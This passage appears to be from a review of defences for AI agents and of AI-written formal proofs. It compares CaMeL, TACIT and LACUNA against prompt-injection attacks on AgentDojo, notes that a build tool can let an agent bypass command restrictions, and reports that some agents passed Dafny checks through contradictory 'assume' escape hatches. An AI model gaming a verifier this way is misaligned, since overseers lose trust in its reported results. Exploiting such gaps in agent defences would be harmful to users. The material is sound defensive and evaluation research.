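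Garby and colleagues also show how to recover some of the lost capability. Their own agent writes in a small new language and can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular purpose. It must do this in the program it writes before reading any outside data, so hostile text in that data cannot cause it to make an exception. Qwen3.7-plus solved 75.0% of the banking tasks with such exceptions and 62.5% without them, and MiMo-v2.5 solved 64.6% and 54.2%. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is impossible if the rules allow no exceptions. The exceptions let through only 2 of 1,296 attacks.

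With its rules on, this agent did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off, even though no model had been trained on the agent's language. This is further evidence that the policy affects performance more than the language's rarity does, at least for short programs.

### TACIT and CaMeL on the same tasks

Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on AgentDojo with the same two models that CaMeL's developers had used, and compared the results with CaMeL's published scores. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

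| Domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's scores as comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high TACIT scored 29 points lower than CaMeL on workspace tasks (email, calendar and files) and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. With Gemini, CaMeL almost completely failed at travel tasks, where TACIT did well. The comparison doesn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't measure how much capability an agent loses with either system.

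On workspace tasks, CaMeL gained 28 points when o4-mini-high replaced Gemini, but TACIT gained only 2, so something other than the model's ability seems to have limited TACIT.

The sealed containers are a likely cause. In TACIT's version of these tasks, nearly every function that reads an email, file or chat message returns a sealed container, so the agent has to write code for text it cannot see. CaMeL's planner cannot see the text either, but it receives censored error messages when its program fails. In TACIT, an error inside `map` might reveal something about the secret, so the system hides the error. The user then gets an empty answer while the agent treats the run as a success. The agent's instructions include a long warning about this, which suggests that it happened often.

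A less strict design could reveal the type of error but not its details. This would leak a little information but let the agent correct mistakes it currently never learns about.

### LACUNA: programs with gaps for the agent to fill

The same research group went further in May 2026. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let a developer leave a gap in a Scala program for a model to fill while the program runs:

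```scala
val late: List[Invoice] =
  agent("find the invoices more than 30 days overdue")
```

When the program reaches this line, the model writes code that may use any variable or function available there. The compiler checks that the code produces a list of invoices and sends any errors back to the model. The code may contain more `agent` calls, so the model can divide its work into smaller tasks.

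The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose the model writes one line that deducts 50 from an account balance and another that returns text where the program needs a number. Python would make the deduction and then fail, whereas LACUNA would reject both lines and leave the balance unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues first tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions about a fixed collection of documents:

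| Model | Correct answers | Retries per question |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 27.1% | 0.7 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 26.2% | 0.4 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.2% | 0.5 |

The compiler rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek's programs, and DeepSeek needed no retry on two-thirds of the questions. The experiment cannot support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that type checking "adds no accuracy cost", because they did not run the same models with tool calls or unchecked code.

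They did include a tool-calling baseline on τ²-bench, with one run of each of 392 tasks:

| Domain | DeepSeek, tool calls | DeepSeek, LACUNA | Gemini, tool calls | Gemini, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| All tasks | 90.0% | 76.0% | 33.2% | 29.1% |

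DeepSeek scored 14 points below the baseline, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 18 points by Wang's approximation, so Zhao and colleagues are wrong to call its result "on par" with the baseline. Gemini's overall loss of 4 points could be due to chance.

The compiler rejected 22% of DeepSeek's programs in the retail domain, where DeepSeek needed about seven retries per task. It rejected 3% of Gemini's programs in retail and 89% in telecom. These rates are far higher than TACIT's, and the capability loss is also larger, even though both systems use Scala and two of the domains are the same.

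The loss has several possible causes. The models were different, and Zhao and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, as they did for the baseline, which may hurt an agent more when it has to write whole programs. Agents using LACUNA also have to write more complicated code that combines tool results, earlier parts of the conversation and the company's rules. Permission objects are an unlikely cause, because tracking them is optional in LACUNA and the τ²-bench tools appear as ordinary typed functions. Most of the loss probably comes from the difficulty of writing correct Scala, which better training could reduce.

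On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed slightly more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight combinations of model and domain. Like TACIT, it was far behind CaMeL with o4-mini-high, completing 55.5% of workspace tasks and 49.5% of Slack tasks.

### Who writes the interfaces

Somebody has to tell the compiler which functions exist, what permissions they need and which data is secret. TACIT's library is about 1,000 lines of Scala and requires an expert in capture checking, but all agents can share it. Each new domain also needs a typed interface to its tools. The airline and retail interfaces are a few hundred lines each, about as long as the JSON descriptions they replace.

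Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could help write these interfaces from existing tool descriptions, with people reviewing them before use. Review matters because the compiler accepts the interface without checking it. If a function sends data over the network but its type mentions no permission object, the compiler will treat it as pure and let a program call it on a secret. The compiler also cannot check what a model does on another computer. TACIT assumes that the trusted model that reads secrets keeps no record of them, and whoever runs that model must ensure this.

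Developers also have to decide how much each agent may do. In LACUNA, the code that fills a gap can use every permission available at that point in the program, so a developer who makes too many available gives up much of the protection. Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues note that the compiler cannot stop a model from misusing a permission that its task needs.

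### What external commands leave unguarded

The guarantee does not cover other programs that an agent starts. TACIT lets developers list the commands an agent may run, and it can block commands such as `cat` and `rm` that would bypass the rules for files.

Odersky and colleagues give `git diff` and `sbt` as examples of commands that are safe to allow. But `sbt`, Scala's build tool, is a bad example because it runs the project's own code and a build file that is itself a program. An agent that can edit those files and then run `sbt` can do anything the `sbt` process can do.

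Coding agents are most exposed to this problem because they have to run the programs they change to test them. On SWE-bench Lite, Scala's rules applied to the scripts that edited the Python projects but not to the Python code itself. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical, and for a coding agent the sandbox would provide most of the protection. Capture checking is better suited to agents that handle email, records or payments, which can take every action through typed functions and never need to run an outside program.

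## Code with proofs: success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Capture checking can stop an agent from leaking a file, but it accepts programs that give wrong answers. Ruling out such programs takes a specification and a proof, and until recently agents usually failed at the proof. On Verina, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, the best model in the original 2025 tests proved 4.9% of the programs correct. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 Rust programs. Agents still fail more often when they have to find the supporting facts themselves or make several functions work together.

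### Proofs of existing code

The 1,007 programs come from VeriContest, a May 2026 benchmark of programming-contest problems. Each problem has a specification for Verus, a working Rust solution and a Verus proof. Ten models received the specification and the code and had to write the proof. GPT-5.5 did best, proving 13.95% of the programs correct with a single attempt at each.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the specifications and code into Lean with a tool they had built. Opus 5.5 had up to three hours to prove each theorem. It could test drafts in Lean without limit and submit up to 40 versions. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs on the first submission, and no proof needed more than seven submissions.

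Part of the improvement comes from this feedback and part from better models. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every reasoning setting. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 proved eight at its lowest setting and ten at the others, while the older Haiku 4.5 proved none at any setting.

Opus 5.5 did almost as well in Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues gave it the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowed up to ten attempts at each. It proved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. The model may have seen some of the Verus proofs in training, because they had been public since May, but it could not have seen Lean proofs because none existed.

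Translating the problems into Lean slightly narrowed their range. The researchers had to rewrite the code or part of the specification for 27 problems because their tools could not handle features such as hash maps, text characters or floating-point numbers.

Agents have also done well on theorems from projects larger than the short contest programs. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) used 100 theorems from 11 Lean projects, including compilers and type systems. Claude Opus 5 proved all 100 with Anthropic's standard coding agent, compared with 65 in an earlier published test of Gemini 3 Pro. Only 89 of the 100 proofs met a stricter rule about unproved assumptions, which a proof can inherit from unfinished lemmas elsewhere in a project.

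The success rate was much lower on a harder test. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used a model to write Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translated the solutions into Lean, and used a model to write statements about them. Claude Fable 5, in a system that can split a proof among many agents, proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases and 31.0% of the explicit contracts. For example, it could not prove that a merge sort with eight loops always finishes without an error.

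This result is hard to compare with the perfect score on VeriContest, although both projects used versions of the same translation tool. Every VeriContest problem came with a proof that its program met its specification. Nobody knows how many of the model-written statements are true, and some may be impossible to prove. The models and time limits also differed.

### Hints for a solver, proofs for Lean

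In Dafny and Verus, an agent writes a program with *annotations*, which are hints for the verifier, and the SMT solver does most of the reasoning. The most important annotations are usually loop invariants. The Dafny program for finding the largest number in a list had three:

```dafny
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant best in xs
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= best
```

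Dafny checks that each invariant holds before the loop starts and that each pass preserves it. After the loop, Dafny can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition `i < |xs|` is false. With the first invariant, this implies that `i` equals the length of the list. The last invariant therefore covers the whole list, as the specification requires. If the agent leaves out that invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though it is correct.

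Verus works in much the same way, but the agent has more to prove because Rust's integers have fixed sizes, while Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit. For example, before adding two numbers in Verus, the agent may have to show that the sum will fit.

In Lean, the agent also has to give the reasoning that connects these facts. This short proof shows that the larger of two numbers is always one of the two:

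```lean
example (a m : Int) : max a m = a ∨ max a m = m := by
  cases le_total a m with
  | inl h => right; exact max_eq_right h
  | inr h => left; exact max_eq_left h
```

The first line states the fact, and the second splits the proof into two cases, depending on which number is larger. The last two lines each prove one case. `max_eq_right` and `max_eq_left` are lemmas from Lean's library whose names the agent has to know or look up. Lean has automation too, such as the `simp` command, which simplifies an expression, but the agent decides where to use it.

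When a Dafny proof fails, the verifier reports which condition it could not prove, and the agent has to work out which fact is missing. Lean shows the agent what remains to be proved after each step. Anyone can recheck a finished Lean proof from its file.

Older models had different difficulties in each system. In *AlgoVeri*'s tests, Gemini 3 Flash soon stopped making syntax errors in Dafny and spent most of its remaining attempts on failed proofs. In Verus, it still made many syntax and type errors after 15 rounds, because it had to follow both Rust's rules and the verifier's. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist.

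### How a fold creates an extra lemma

An ordinary coding choice can make a proof much longer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, illustrate this with two Lean programs that find the largest number in a list. Both have to meet the same specification, which states that the result `m` is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it:

```lean
def Spec (xs : List Int) (m : Int) : Prop :=
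  m ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m
```

One version calls itself on a shorter list:

```lean
def listMaxA : (xs : List Int) → xs ≠ [] → Int
  | [a], _ => a
  | a :: b :: rs, _ => max a (listMaxA (b :: rs) (by simp))
```

If the list has one number, the program returns it. Otherwise it sets aside the first number, `a`, finds the largest of the rest, and returns the larger of the two.

The proof follows the same steps. The program clearly meets the specification for a list with one number. For a longer list, the proof needs to assume only that the program meets the specification for the rest of the list, which is one item shorter. Call the result for the rest `m`. If `a ≤ m`, the program returns `m`, which is in the list and is at least as large as everything in it. If `a` is larger, the program returns `a`, which exceeds `m` and therefore everything else in the list.

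The other version uses a *fold*, a standard function that goes through a list and updates a running value:

```lean
def listMaxB (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) : Int :=
  xs.foldl max xs.head!
```

This code starts with the first number and replaces the running value whenever it finds a larger one. Many programmers would prefer it because it is shorter, but the same proof does not work for it.

For the list 3, 5, 2, the fold's running value is 5 after it has processed 3 and 5, and only the list containing 2 remains. The specification covers only a fold that starts with the first number of its list, which here would be 2. The remaining step starts with 5, so the proof cannot use the specification for it.

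The agent has to find and prove a more general statement about folds:

```lean
lemma foldl_max_gen (init : Int) (ys : List Int) :
  ys.foldl max init ∈ init :: ys ∧
  ∀ z ∈ init :: ys, z ≤ ys.foldl max init
```

This lemma states that, for any starting value `init`, the result is either `init` or a number from the list, and is at least as large as `init` and every number in the list. The specification for `listMaxB` then follows by setting `init` to the first number. The proof for the recursive version takes about 20 lines, while the proof for the fold version takes about 35 because it needs the lemma.

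The Dafny version needs a similar fact, which its last two invariants express. The agent still has to find these invariants, but the solver proves them.

In larger programs, the wrong choice of algorithm can make the proof unmanageable. Li and colleagues asked agents to write a verified function that deletes a value from a red-black tree, a data structure that keeps values in order. One attempt that adjusted the existing tree had reached 6,344 lines without a finished proof. An agent that rebuilt the tree from the remaining values finished in 1,105 lines. However, rebuilding a large tree for every deletion is slow, so a developer may not want the program that is easiest to prove.

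### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues use *vericoding* to mean writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their 2025 benchmark has 12,504 specifications. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, so Dafny appears to be the easiest of the three and Lean the hardest.

These rates cover only the 2,334 Dafny tasks, 2,166 Verus tasks and 2,361 Lean tasks that remained after quality checks. A task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it, with five attempts per model on most tasks. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

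The Lean total excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. The models together solved 41.8% of those, and including these tasks would raise the Lean rate from 27% to about 36%.

The tasks come from several sources, and the difference between languages depends on which source one looks at:

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short exercises | 93% | 26% | 8% |
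| Verina | 87% | 47% | 25% |
| APPS, coding problems | 83% | 39% | 39% |
| NumPy, functions from a mathematical library | 78% | 56% | 8% |

On the APPS problems, the models did equally well in Verus and Lean. The NumPy tasks, which make up a quarter of the Lean set, required a Lean feature that was new at the time. Without them, the overall Lean success rate would have been about 33%.

Tasks from the same source may also differ between languages. The Lean versions of the HumanEval exercises came from another benchmark with its own specifications. Language models translated many of the other specifications. In a sample of successful solutions, the researchers judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

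Dafny was the easiest of the three languages for 2025 models, with the highest success rate by a wide margin for every source in the table. The results do not show how much harder Verus or Lean was.

### The same contracts in three languages

*AlgoVeri* compares Dafny, Verus and Lean more fairly because it uses the same specifications, or *contracts*, in all three. Specialists wrote contracts for 77 textbook algorithms, including sorting, finding shortest paths in a network and keeping trees balanced. The agent receives the contract and writes the program and its proof.

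A contract usually describes the result, not the method. Bubble sort and merge sort both meet a contract for sorting, although bubble sort is far slower on long lists. The researchers therefore had a language model check whether each verified program used the algorithm they had asked for. The table shows how many of the 77 programs the verifier accepted, followed by how many also passed this check:

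| Model and limit | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 38 → 33 | 11 → 9 | 18 → 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 43 → 31 | 20 → 19 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 10 tries of 15 rounds | 34 → 22 | 10 → 8 | 20 → 11 |

Even with the same contracts in all three languages, Dafny remained by far the easiest for these models. Gemini did better in Verus than in Lean, while GPT-OSS did the reverse. Sharing contracts may have put Lean at a disadvantage, because some were not written in a natural style for Lean.

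The check removed two kinds of program. Some used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a union-find structure (which tracks connected groups) without the step that makes it fast. These programs still give correct answers, so the proof provides the promised safety. Others used escape hatches, such as an `assume` with a contradiction in Dafny, and their "proofs" guarantee nothing. The published scores combine the two kinds, so you can't tell from them how often the agents cheated.

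A simple filter can catch most escape hatches, but it is harder to enforce the use of a fast algorithm. A developer can either add a limit on the number of steps to the contract, which makes the proof harder, or measure the program's speed separately.

These scores are out of date. In tests by Li and colleagues later in 2026, which also checked the algorithm, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 37 of the 77 tasks in Lean. When supplied with the code, the Claude Fable 5 system from Ganguly and colleagues proved or refuted all 77. Recent results for Dafny are fewer, but in *Djinnlang* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both wrote verified Dafny programs for all three specifications they received.

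### Verina: from 4.9% to 77.2%

The Verina benchmark has the longest record of results in Lean. When Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Verina*, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but found a proof for only 4.9% in one attempt. The difference shows that proofs were the main obstacle, but it doesn't measure lost capability, because tests and proofs check different things.

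Later systems did far better, though under different conditions:

| System | What it received | Limit | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 2025 | Specification and code | One attempt | Proof | 4.9% |
| Several general models | Specification and code | 128 attempts | Proof | 10.6–19.6% |
| Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, 2025 | Specification and code | Not stated | Proof | 84.7% |
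| GPT-5.5 with joint planning, August 2026 | Specification and a required method | $30 and 180 minutes | Program, proof and required method | 77.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 system, October 2026 | Specification and code | One run | Proof or refutation | 100% |

The 77.2% is for a harder task than the 84.7%, because GPT-5.5 had to write the program as well as the proof. The last row also counts *refutations*, which are proofs that the supplied program does not meet its specification. Aristotle proved 160 tasks and refuted another 23. *AlgoVeri* notes that Harmonic found mistakes in about 10% of Verina's specifications, so a system that is only allowed to prove programs correct could not reach 100%.

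Repeated attempts help (second row), but agents gain more from reading Lean's error messages and revising their work. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 solved 72.0% of the tasks as an ordinary agent with Lean tools and no special instructions. Most of the progress since 2025 therefore came from better models and the chance to revise.

Joint planning raised the result from 72.0% to 77.2%. Before writing any code, the agent drafts several plans, each setting out the program's structure, the main facts to prove and the lemmas it expects to need. It then chooses the plan that has the easiest proof and still uses the required method. In the list example, before committing to the fold, the agent would find out that the fold needs an extra lemma.

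A difference of 5.2 points on 189 tasks could be due to chance, especially with one run per task, but joint planning scored highest in all 12 combinations of four models and three benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.7, it also beat planning only the program by 3.3 to 8.3 points, so the benefit does not come only from planning before writing.

The limits of $30 and 180 minutes per task probably affected the scores. Opus 4.7 failed on 48 Verina tasks even with joint planning. Of those runs, 26 ended because of a timeout or a tool failure, and only 4 failed because the plan was inadequate.

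### Libraries with linked functions

Most Verina tasks require only one function, but real software consists of functions that depend on each other. Li and colleagues built Lean4Commit0 from 108 open-source libraries, mostly in Python. In each task, the agent must write all the main functions of one library in Lean and prove every theorem about them. Under the same limits of $30 and 180 minutes, Claude Opus 4.7 with joint planning did best, completing 24 of the 108 libraries (22.2%). GPT-5.5 completed 20.

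The score is low partly because a library has 4.8 theorems on average, and failing one fails the whole task. Opus 4.7 solved 74.6% of the tasks on Verina. If it had the same chance with each theorem in a library, and the theorems were independent, it would complete about 24% of the libraries. Theorems in the same library are probably not independent, since an agent that can prove one is more likely to prove the rest. That would raise the expected rate, so the individual theorems are probably also harder than Verina's tasks.

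Theorems that link functions are a likely reason. One task, based on the memchr library, requires a function that finds the first occurrence of a byte in some data and another that finds the last. A theorem about both states that one finds the byte exactly when the other does. To prove it, the agent must show that each function searches all of the data and reports a match only if there is one. If the two functions use different methods or represent positions differently, the agent also has to prove facts that connect them.

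On Lean4Commit0, Opus 4.7 completed 22.2% of the libraries when it planned the code and proof together, 17.6% when it wrote the code and then the proof without a plan, and 13.9% when it planned only the code. Planning only the code may not have helped because an agent that writes each function separately can easily choose two good designs that are hard to connect. On the memchr task, only the agent that planned the code and proof together succeeded.

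The budget was again a constraint. On the most expensive quarter of the libraries, Opus 4.7 with joint planning spent an average of $28.70 per task, just under the $30 limit. The 22.2% score reflects what agents could do in August 2026 within that limit, and a newer model or a larger budget might raise it considerably.

### When the agent has to find the lemmas

The strong results for existing code also depend on how much help the agent receives. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of the 849 proof tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench, which come from real Verus projects, but the benchmark supplies the lemmas that each proof uses. Someone who verifies new software has to discover those lemmas. One original Verus proof used 17 lemmas for a short function that checks whether a list is in order, with no number appearing more than twice.

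*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) took six real Verus projects and removed their supporting lemmas step by step. The tasks range from proving one missing lemma to working from the program and its specification with none of the original supporting lemmas. The paper tested agents based on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a budget of $5 per attempt. All three did worse and spent more when they had fewer lemmas to work from.

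On a sample of 60 proof targets, the strongest agent reached the highest level for 52 but could reliably solve only 35% of all the levels. The figures differ because the agent failed mostly on targets with long proofs, and the three longest account for nearly half of the 2,784 levels. So an agent can verify most parts of a real project without the project's lemmas, but it may still be unable to complete the few largest proofs at this price.

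Five dollars is a tight limit for such proofs, since Opus 4.5 spent an average of $13.65 per task on VeruSAGE-Bench even with the lemmas supplied. The successful agents rarely rediscovered the original lemmas. GPT-6 Sol usually divided up the proof differently, which suggests that it was not reproducing published solutions.

### Contracts that a wrong program can meet

A high proof success rate is weak evidence of correctness if the contracts specify little about the result. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for the HumanEval exercises, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had an `ensures` line. For the rest, Dafny had no statement about the result to prove. The prompt had included example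 tests, but Dafny assumed they would pass instead of proving it.

A program can also have a contract that is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof does not refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another. Most of these failures probably come from specifications that did not capture the problem, although errors in the tests or the translation could explain some.

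Contracts that link several functions are especially easy to get wrong. One Lean4Commit0 task is based on Fabric, a Python tool for managing remote computers. Its settings have levels, and a value set at a higher level should take precedence over one set at a lower level. Written out in full, one of the theorems reads:

```lean
theorem set_get (cfg : Config) (k : String)
    (v : ConfigValue) (level : ConfigLevel) :
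    (cfg.set k v level).get k = some v
```

The theorem states that if a program sets `k` to the value `v` and then looks up `k`, it gets `v`. This applies to every configuration, including one in which `k` already has a value at a higher level. In that case, the new, lower-level value must override the higher-level one, which is the opposite of precedence. The task has another theorem meant to enforce precedence, but it covers only the case where the higher-level value comes last. A program that ignores levels and always returns the latest value satisfies both theorems.

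The task had passed three automated checks, including one that tests whether the contract rejects deliberately altered versions of the original program. An agent that completes the task produces a valid proof about a program that does not do what Fabric's users need.

Models are also worse at writing specifications than at writing code. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.2% of the problems but a correct specification for only 48.3%. When it had to produce the specification, the program and the proof from a description in English, it succeeded on 5.3%. Opus 5.5 started from specifications that experts had reviewed when it got its perfect score. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how much of that success will carry over to their customers' software, which comes without a specification.

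## What verified code costs when the proof succeeds

Even when a model can find every proof, verification may make software more expensive, slower or harder to change, and it covers only what someone has specified. The best data on price and speed come from *Djinnlang*, a September 2026 project in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met every specification they received.

### Programs written only as specifications

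In Djinnlang, people write specifications and no code. A translator turns each specification into a list of *obligations*, which are pieces of code or proof that a model has to supply, and Dafny checks the result. A complete source file for finding the largest number in a list could look like this:

```
func largest(xs: seq<int>) -> best: int
requires |xs| > 0:
  best in xs
  for x in xs:
    x <= best
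```

The model must prove that its code always returns an acceptable answer. Unusually, it must also prove that there is never more than one. If q(x, o) means that the output o is acceptable for the input x, then for every valid x:

if q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂

If the author forgot the line `best in xs`, the answers 5, 6 and 7 would all be acceptable for the list 3, 5, 2. The proof would then fail and expose the omission, which ordinary Dafny would let through. The rule wouldn't catch an author who accidentally wrote `x >= best`, because the specification would still be unambiguous, even though the function would find the smallest number instead of the largest.

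The researchers had both agents build a Sudoku solver, a file compressor that must find the shortest possible encoding, and an interpreter for a small programming language. Each agent wrote a verified version and then had one round to make it faster. The three specifications gave rise to 256 obligations, and both agents met all of them. GPT-6 Astra also met the 2,106 obligations for Djinnlang's own compiler. This table counts lines, leaving out blank lines and comments for the three small programs:

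| Program | Specification | Claude: code | Claude: proof | GPT-6 Astra: code | GPT-6 Astra: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, first version | 70 | 303 | 929 | 76 | 348 |
| Sudoku, faster version | 70 | 448 | 1,274 | 197 | 468 |
| Compressor, first version | 81 | 448 | 2,339 | 72 | 206 |
| Compressor, faster version | 81 | 545 | 2,585 | 210 | 356 |
| Interpreter, first version | 166 | 257 | 655 | 187 | 395 |
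| Interpreter, faster version | 166 | 1,440 | 2,564 | 359 | 514 |
| Djinnlang compiler | 4,088 | – | – | 4,715 | 31,823 |

A reviewer needs to read only the specification, which saves a lot of work when the code is much longer, as it is in Claude's faster interpreter. But GPT-6 Astra's first versions were about the same length as their specifications, and the compiler's specification is 87% as long as its code. The researchers deliberately stated requirements in several ways in that specification so that Dafny could catch contradictions.

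At list prices, Claude's work on the three small programs cost $1,026 ($360 for the first versions and $666 for making them faster) and took 21 hours. GPT-6 Astra's cost about $47 and took 33 minutes, though its listed stages add up to only $39.50. The true price difference is probably smaller, because GPT-6 Astra's logs omit a type of charge that makes up most of Claude's total.

The compiler took GPT-6 Astra several days and 1.4 billion tokens, which would have cost an estimated $1,950. That is 93 cents per obligation, about five times the rate for its three small programs, so verification costs may rise faster than program size.

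These prices don't show how many times more verified code costs than unverified code, because nobody had the same agents write the same programs without proofs. In Endoh's experiment, an older Claude model wrote programs of a few hundred lines for less than a dollar each. The first verified versions here averaged $120 for Claude and about $5 for GPT-6 Astra. That suggests verification multiplies the cost by somewhere between ten and a few hundred, but this is only a guess because the tasks and models differ so much.

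Even the higher price is tiny compared with the cost of human verification. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) mention in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* that experts spent four person-years verifying the part of Amazon's cloud service that controls who can access what.

### Verified programs that run slowly

The two agents' programs met the same specifications but ran at very different speeds. These are times for the faster versions, in seconds:

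| Task | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.13 | 47.84 | 368 |
| 3,000 Sudoku puzzles with one solution each | 0.31 | 4.31 | 14 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.63 | 25.63 | 41 |
| Compressing 2 MB of DNA data | 0.24 | 28.55 | 119 |
| Interpreting a billion steps | 18.5 | 189.3 | 10 |
| Interpreting a deeply recursive calculation | 6.5 | 714.5 | 110 |

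GPT-6 Astra's first versions did even worse. Its Sudoku solver did not finish within 15 minutes, and its compressor crashed almost immediately because it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. Dafny had accepted both programs, but the proofs guarantee only that any answer they produce is correct, not that the computer has enough time and memory to produce one.

The difference arose because the specifications set no limits on running time. A solver that tries every possible grid meets the same specification as one that quickly rules out impossible digits. Claude's agents also worked much harder on speed, spending 12 hours on the interpreter alone, while GPT-6 Astra spent 13 minutes. The researchers say it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra would have caught up if given more time.

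The results therefore don't show how much verification slows the agents' programs. Measuring that would require timing unverified programs written by the same models. The researchers did not do this, although they had reference versions in Python and C to check the answers against. The proofs cannot slow a program, because the Dafny compiler receives only the code. Verification can slow it indirectly if an agent chooses a simple algorithm because a faster one would be harder to prove correct.

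In Djinnlang's optimisation round, the researchers tested speed separately and accepted a change only if the proofs still held and the program ran faster. Under this rule, Claude made its interpreter about four times as fast. An advantage of verified code is that an agent can replace an algorithm with a much more complicated one without anyone having to check that it still gives the right answers.

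### Cheaper proofs from a small model

A verifier also makes weak models practical, because it can pick out one correct proof among hundreds of failures. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to do this in Verus. The researchers found only eight open-source systems with Verus proofs, totaling under 200,000 lines, so they created their own training data.

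Researchers used a process called VeruSyn to produce 6.9 million verified programs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to write programs with specifications and proofs, ran Verus on the results and removed near-duplicates. Verus experts wrote close to 1,000 example programs so that the data would cover the whole language. The researchers also added 4,557 training examples taken from Claude Sonnet 4.5's logs as it worked on proofs, and trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on all the data.

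They then tested the models on 560 proofs from real systems, none of which had supplied training examples. Each model could make 100 attempts at a proof, followed by up to 500 revisions:

| Model | Proved | Cost per task | Cost per proof found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder with VeruSyn training | 49% | $0.61 | $1.24 |
| o4-mini | 24% | $16.93 | $71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | $39.24 | $73 |

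The trained Qwen model proved almost as much as Sonnet for one sixty-fourth of the price, not counting the cost of creating the data and training on it. Without the training, Qwen proved 19%.

The 6.9 million synthetic programs contributed less to this result than the 4,557 examples did. Qwen proved 20% of the tasks when trained only on the programs and 41% when trained only on the examples. The synthetic data helped more on short algorithmic programs, where Qwen proved 84% with that data alone and 58% with the examples alone. Synthetic data seems to teach a model the language and its simpler proofs, but not how to work through a large system.

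A strong model can also cost less than Sonnet did. Sonnet had to write proofs without an agent's tools, and most of its outputs, up to 600 per task, were wasted on the hardest problems. Claude Opus 4.5, as an agent, solved nearly all of the full benchmark for about a third of Sonnet's price per task. A developer who needs every function verified could try the small model first and give the tasks it fails to a stronger agent.

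### Proofs that break when the code changes

Developers may have to redo a proof whenever they change the code. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often proofs survive *refactoring* (reorganising code without changing what it does). They made 458 altered versions of programs from Verina, used Lean to prove that each version behaved exactly like the original, and then checked whether the original proof still worked.

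Proofs can break even though the behaviour is the same. For example, a programmer might move the body of a function into a helper:

```lean
-- before
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

-- after
private def helper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := helper n
```

A proof about `lastDigit` might begin with `unfold lastDigit`, which replaces the function's name with its definition. Before the change, that definition is `n % 10`, and the proof can continue with facts about remainders. After the change, the definition is only `helper n`, so the next step may fail. Writing `unfold lastDigit helper` instead repairs the proof.

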